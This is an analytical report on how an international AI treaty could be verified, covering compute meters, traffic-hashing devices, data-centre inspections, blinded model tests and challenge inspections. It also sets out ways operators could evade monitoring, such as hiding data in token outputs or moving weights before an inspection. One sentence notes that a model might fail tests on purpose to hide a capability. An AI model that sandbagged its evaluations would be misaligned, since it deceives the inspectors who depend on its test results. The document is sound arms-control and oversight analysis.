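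A more ambitious idea is a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. If the computation needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 2.4 × 10^23 in 5.5 years to cover the same capability. A hundred old H100s without meters, housed in a container, could do that much in about 70 days.

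#### Recording a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the declared work and compares the output.

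Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of every one. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96).

The design also tries to spare each side from having to trust a processor that the other could have altered. Splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends. This could matter between the United States and China, whose cooperation *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines.

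One large leak remains because a second run of a model may not reproduce the first exactly. The inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could shrink the leak. The device could not detect somebody who carried the weights out on a drive.

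It would not stop hidden work inside the data centre either, though it would make the results harder to export. To find such work, inspectors could compare the hours that a site's chips were available with the hours its declared projects used, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium. Small gaps would matter here too. Ten thousand H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Running at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in an unexplained 5% of those hours, more than twice the threshold that a sixfold fall would require after two years.

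#### Tested or only designed?

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from cooperating operators. In one trial that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on work that an operator has disguised.

| Tool | In use or tested | Still undemonstrated |
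|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Nvidia's tool, on over 100,000 chips | Resistance to a government that tampers with chips |
| Attestation | Single chips | Whole training clusters |
| Counting operations | Counters for finding faults | A tamper-resistant meter |
| Recognising AI training | 95% accuracy with cooperative operators | Accuracy against disguised work |
| Recording traffic | Similar components in other networks | The complete device |

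Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. An independent team could then measure the device's detection rate by trying to smuggle data past it. Nobody ever measured such a rate for biological inspections.

### Is compute a useful warning sign?

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that computation is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict the supply of chips, and computation can be quantified. Baker notes that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. He argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed.

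But Baker is writing about training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and his argument weakens as that number falls. The nuclear record is also a warning, because an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Critics object that computation measures the effort that went into a model, not what it can do. Astra's scores support this objection, because the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came entirely from the harness and would not have shown up in any record of chips, electricity or training. Copied weights are a more serious problem, because they can give a new owner the full capability with almost no computation.

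These objections are decisive against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. They are weaker against a rule that uses the threshold to choose which developers to test, much as the CWC uses its Schedules to choose which plants to inspect but does not define chemical weapons by them. Under such a rule, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would lose some time to testing. A dangerous model below the threshold would escape automatic testing, but it would still be illegal if the agreement banned the capability itself.

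Compute is therefore a useful warning sign for now, mainly for new models from developers that need very large clusters. Finding no large training run is much less informative, because models can be copied without one and the clusters needed to train a capable model get smaller each year.

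## Which inspection rules could an AI agreement borrow?

Governments can tell from a large training run which developer to look at, but they still need rules about who may enter, what the host may hide and who decides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty with such rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. But several of the draft's articles borrow openly from the CWC, so it is a convenient test of how well chemical rules fit a data centre.

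### A ban by purpose

An AI version of the general purpose criterion could forbid training, keeping or running a model that can attack computer networks, unless it is for a permitted purpose and the model's type and scale of use fit that purpose. A security company that tests its clients' defences needs a model that can break into computers, but it would struggle to justify running 100,000 copies at once. Governments would have to agree on the permitted purposes, and developers would have to declare what each powerful model is for.

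The owner of a model can change its purpose by typing a different instruction, whereas a pesticide maker that wanted to produce nerve agent would need at least other ingredients and some changes to the plant. An inspector who confirms that a model is doing innocent work one day therefore learns little about what it will do the next. This rules out inspecting for purpose directly, but it is not a reason to drop a ban based on purpose. The CWC has such a ban and bases its inspections on a list of chemicals.

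Scher and colleagues avoid the question of intent by presuming it. Their draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, and anyone who breaks its training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The CWC's members took a similar shortcut in their 2021 decision on aerosols. But the presumption will often be false. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and most of their developers presumably wanted a commercial product. The draft therefore lets honest developers seek advance permission from a technical body for larger runs, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

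Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with arms control data at Uppsala University, think dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemistry. They argue that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present.

That comparison uses the easiest kind of chemical to judge. A chip is more like a dual-use precursor, which is also sold for ordinary uses. OPCW inspectors have been judging precursors since 1997.

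Chemical precursors and chips still differ in what their misuse produces. If somebody diverts a precursor to weapons, the result is a nerve agent or a similar substance, which an instrument can identify. A misused chip produces a file of numbers, and there is no agreed test for telling a forbidden file from a permitted one.

### Managed access in a data centre

Under managed access, inspectors could walk through a data centre, count the chips and check the cables and power supply, while the operator kept the model's weights and its customers' data hidden. The inspectors would need an inventory to check against. The MIRI draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft also requires each government to update its register of clusters above this threshold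 every 90 days, with serial numbers where available.

Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors may examine the training code and data under supervision, but may not take any data or storage devices away.

Random selection would work well here because large training runs use a lot of equipment. If 50 of a site's 1,000 racks of chips are used for hidden work, inspectors who choose 60 racks at random have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 50.

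Counting was enough for New START, but inspectors at a data centre would also have to recognise what the chips were computing. That is much harder than counting them, and it is the information the operator most wants to hide. A rack that is training a banned model may look the same as one that is answering customers' questions.

Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the hardware so it cannot do the banned work. With 2025 methods, chips training a model have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. If slow cables connect the chips, the cluster can serve customers but is of little use for training, and an inspector can check a cable without reading anyone's data. This works only as long as training needs fast connections, so the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

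Military data centres are a bigger weakness. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and a government with a secret project would naturally put it in one of them. The visits to Soviet and Russian biological laboratories also broke down over military sites. As a fallback, the draft requires chips that nobody can verify to be switched off and stay off, but a defence ministry is unlikely to accept that.

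### Tests that show only the answer

The AI equivalent of the OPCW's blinded analysis would be a sealed computer that runs tests on a model and reports only whether the model stayed within each limit. Both sides would have to trust the computer, agree on the tests, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use, perhaps by comparing hashes. In the MIRI draft's simpler arrangement, officials of the technical body run the tests, and other governments may get a summary but no access to the model.

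Blinding would protect the weights very well. Fifty yes-or-no answers contain at most 50 bits of information, while a 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion, so nobody could rebuild the model from the answers. But a rival could still learn from them which tasks the model fails.

It is less clear that the answers would be informative. Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that earlier verification tools took physical measurements, such as the neutrons coming from a missile, which experts on both sides could check. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Blinding would also make it harder to notice a model that fails on purpose, because an inspector who sees only "no" cannot tell whether the model's answers looked evasive.

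Repeating the test later could reduce the problem. A developer could give inspectors a hash of every model the inspectors test and promise to keep the file. If a better test exists two years later, the inspectors could ask for the same file and run the new test on it, much as the OPCW keeps portions of a chemical sample in reserve. A missing file would be a violation. Retesting would not undo any harm done in the meantime, but a developer that hid a capability would have to worry about every future test as well as the current one.

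### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with. Neither came from an expert on earthquakes, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that would have needed inspectors.

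Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks an AI agreement could get caught in a loop. The host country fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it limits what the monitors receive. Those limits leave doubt about whether the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the host's fear of spying.

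Better analysis can speed up this loop because it extracts more from the same data. A log of when chips were busy may be enough to show that no training run exceeded a limit, but it can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. The host must also expect its rival to keep the log and reanalyze it later with better software.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the United States will sign only if it can detect at least 60% of violations, and China will sign only if monitoring exposes no more than 30% of what China wants to hide. A system that detects 60% and exposes 25% satisfies both. New software then raises detection from the same data to 80%, but also raises exposure to 45%. China now refuses to hand over the data. An American promise to use only the old software does not help, because China cannot check whether the promise is kept.

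Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets, and the inspected side must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the monitors to ignore everything else is not enough. In the example, a filter that removed the revealing parts of the log before it left the building might allow 65% detection and 25% exposure, and China could sign again. Daley admits that nobody knows whether such filters would work against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. No filter can limit what a rival learns from satellites and spies.

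The risk Daley identifies is real, but it varies with the kind of monitoring. Better software could extract more information from detailed logs, but little more from a chip count or a slow cable. Image analysis improved greatly while New START was in force, but that was not why the inspections ended. Russia's president cited Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for suspending the treaty.

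The loop is therefore a good reason to design the filter before the sensor. Daley proposes that governments and companies start testing tools together now to learn what each one detects and what it leaks. Scientists did this for the detection of nuclear tests before there was a treaty banning all such tests, but the work took two decades.

### Challenge inspections, with or without an accuser

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections among those that "have played crucial roles" in making treaties effective. No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, so this power can only have worked as a deterrent, and the paper gives no example of it deterring anyone. In the paper's own case studies, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological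 programme. Nuclear inspectors then went to Iran and confirmed a violation. These cases support a narrower claim, that inspectors are very useful once somebody has told them where to look.

An AI agreement would use challenge inspections mainly to check suspected hidden data centres. The MIRI draft gives the host 24 hours to open the site, compared with about five days under the CWC, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

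Even 24 hours' notice would give an operator time to remove a model. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the operator could copy a 1-terabyte model to another site in about 13 minutes and then erase the original. This would not matter much at an undeclared site, because the draft bans undeclared clusters whatever they are doing, and racks of chips are slow to move. At a declared site, inspectors would need logs that the operator could not rewrite after receiving notice.

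The voting rule is a worse problem. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the CWC's. But the CWC's council votes only on whether to stop an inspection, while the draft requires its Executive Council to reach consensus to start one. The council's first members are the United States and China, and the article on challenge inspections does not exclude an accused member from the decision. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

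A draft without that veto might never attract either state. They would still have their intelligence services and inspectors at each other's declared sites, but those inspectors cannot enter a hidden site.

Governments are reluctant to take the risk of accusing each other, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make some inspections automatic. A monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection, even if no government had complained.

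The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 large data centres, and each innocent one has a 2% chance of triggering an inspection each year. Inspectors would visit about 20 innocent sites a year, which seems tolerable. Covering another 20,000 smaller sites at the same false-alarm rate would add 400 inspections a year.

Automatic triggers also depend on data that a government could falsify or withhold, and they do not force it to let inspectors in. They would probably work best at declared sites in countries that mostly cooperate, where they would resemble better-targeted routine inspections.

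### What the treaty data suggest

The proposal for automatic triggers came out of a two-day event at Uppsala in April 2026, where about 60 participants studied a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, inspectors from an international institution carried out the inspections 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% in two-country treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as national ones.

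All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national surveillance came from treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty among more countries should have such a clause too, because individual countries will do some of the monitoring of chips and power themselves. They want a new institution that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site visits as a backup.

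The data fit that design but cannot show that it works best, because they cover what negotiators chose, not how many violations inspectors caught. The best-known two-country treaties were all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may reflect the habits of those two governments.

A second group at the event tried to measure how strong each treaty's verification is. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

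- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- how independent the inspectors are
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions on satellites and other national surveillance
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84. The BWC scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute these mostly to politics. Washington and Moscow could demand equal access from each other, while treaties with many members produced weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. They expect AI agreements to rely more on lighter measures, such as reporting duties, than on deep access to models and training data.

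The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose themselves. They weighted the number of mechanisms and the depth of access at 2 each, and automatic inspections and coverage at 1.5 each. An online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Small differences between the scores may not be meaningful. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, slightly less than the BWC, although it lets members' observers enter every station in Antarctica at any time and the BWC has no inspectors. The large gap between START I and the BWC would probably remain under any sensible choice of weights.

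### What can outsiders demand today?

Every present arrangement gives outsiders much less than the MIRI draft would.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can get | If somebody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (a proposal) | Inspectors at data centres, approval of training runs, auditors inside some organisations | Sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the hardware |
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and access to a model for testing | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw the model |
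| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the laboratory agrees to show | No legal penalty |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| US-China dialogue | Warnings about serious incidents, exchanges on testing | No penalty |

Only the European Union can compel a developer to cooperate. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, test the models or have independent experts test them, and order companies to withdraw them from the European market. It can also ask for access to the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so an investigation can begin without one government accusing another.

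These powers are strong against a company that wants European customers but don't help against a government, because the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Outside evaluators embedded in a laboratory may notice things that a visiting official would miss. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. But the laboratory decides what the evaluators see and could end the arrangement. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would supply embedded auditors, and a company could not remove them.

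Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press called it a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

Of these arrangements, only the dialogue between the United States and China involves the two governments an agreement would need most. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and China's foreign ministry confirmed it (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

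The AI incident channel that the US and China are planning would not let either side inspect anything. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Such a warning would be useful, but the channel would cover accidents that a government is willing to admit, not a hidden training programme.

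Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the details of the channel were still undecided (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

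### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that inspection rules can keep up with AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the CWC's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days before it needed the Executive Council's approval. By comparison, adding the Novichoks to the CWC's lists took 27 months.

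Changing the threshold quickly solves only part of the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year. After two years at that rate, the 16 chips anyone may own unmonitored could do in under three months what used to take them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, and proposes interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. The CWC never tried to stop advances in chemistry, and enforcing a ban on research would be much harder than counting chips.

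Inspectors would be scarce too. OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn about 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years. Higher pay could solve much of this. A hundred inspectors at 1 million dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, a lot for an inspectorate but little for the governments involved. It would be harder to find people whom both the US and Chinese governments trusted and who did not expect to return to the companies they were inspecting.

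The CWC has regulated private chemical companies through national laws since 1997. Fujimoto and Benz repeat another common objection, that governments built nuclear weapons but private companies are building AI. This is a fair reason not to copy nuclear treaties, but it is a weak argument against copying the CWC. Governments that want an agreement do not need the companies' consent.

The most serious objection is that a cheater could gain far more from AI than from chemical weapons. A country that hid some nerve agent would have a dangerous weapon but would not dominate the world. A country that secretly built a much more capable AI might gain a lead that nobody could close. Suppose a cheater gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is worthwhile on average whenever *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss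 are equal, inspectors need to catch just over half of cheaters to make cheating unattractive. If the gain is 20 times the loss, they need to catch more than 95%, and to do so before the model is finished and copied.

No inspection system in this field has a measured detection rate close to that. Daley accepts the point and proposes a more modest bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but warn each other about large training runs. He thinks the bargain is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that expected this would not want to warn its rival.

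Scher and colleagues reply that cheating would bring no real gain, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the cheater along with everyone else. If governments believed that, *G* would be negative and even weak inspections might be enough. But a leader who thought his own scientists could control the system would still expect to gain from cheating.
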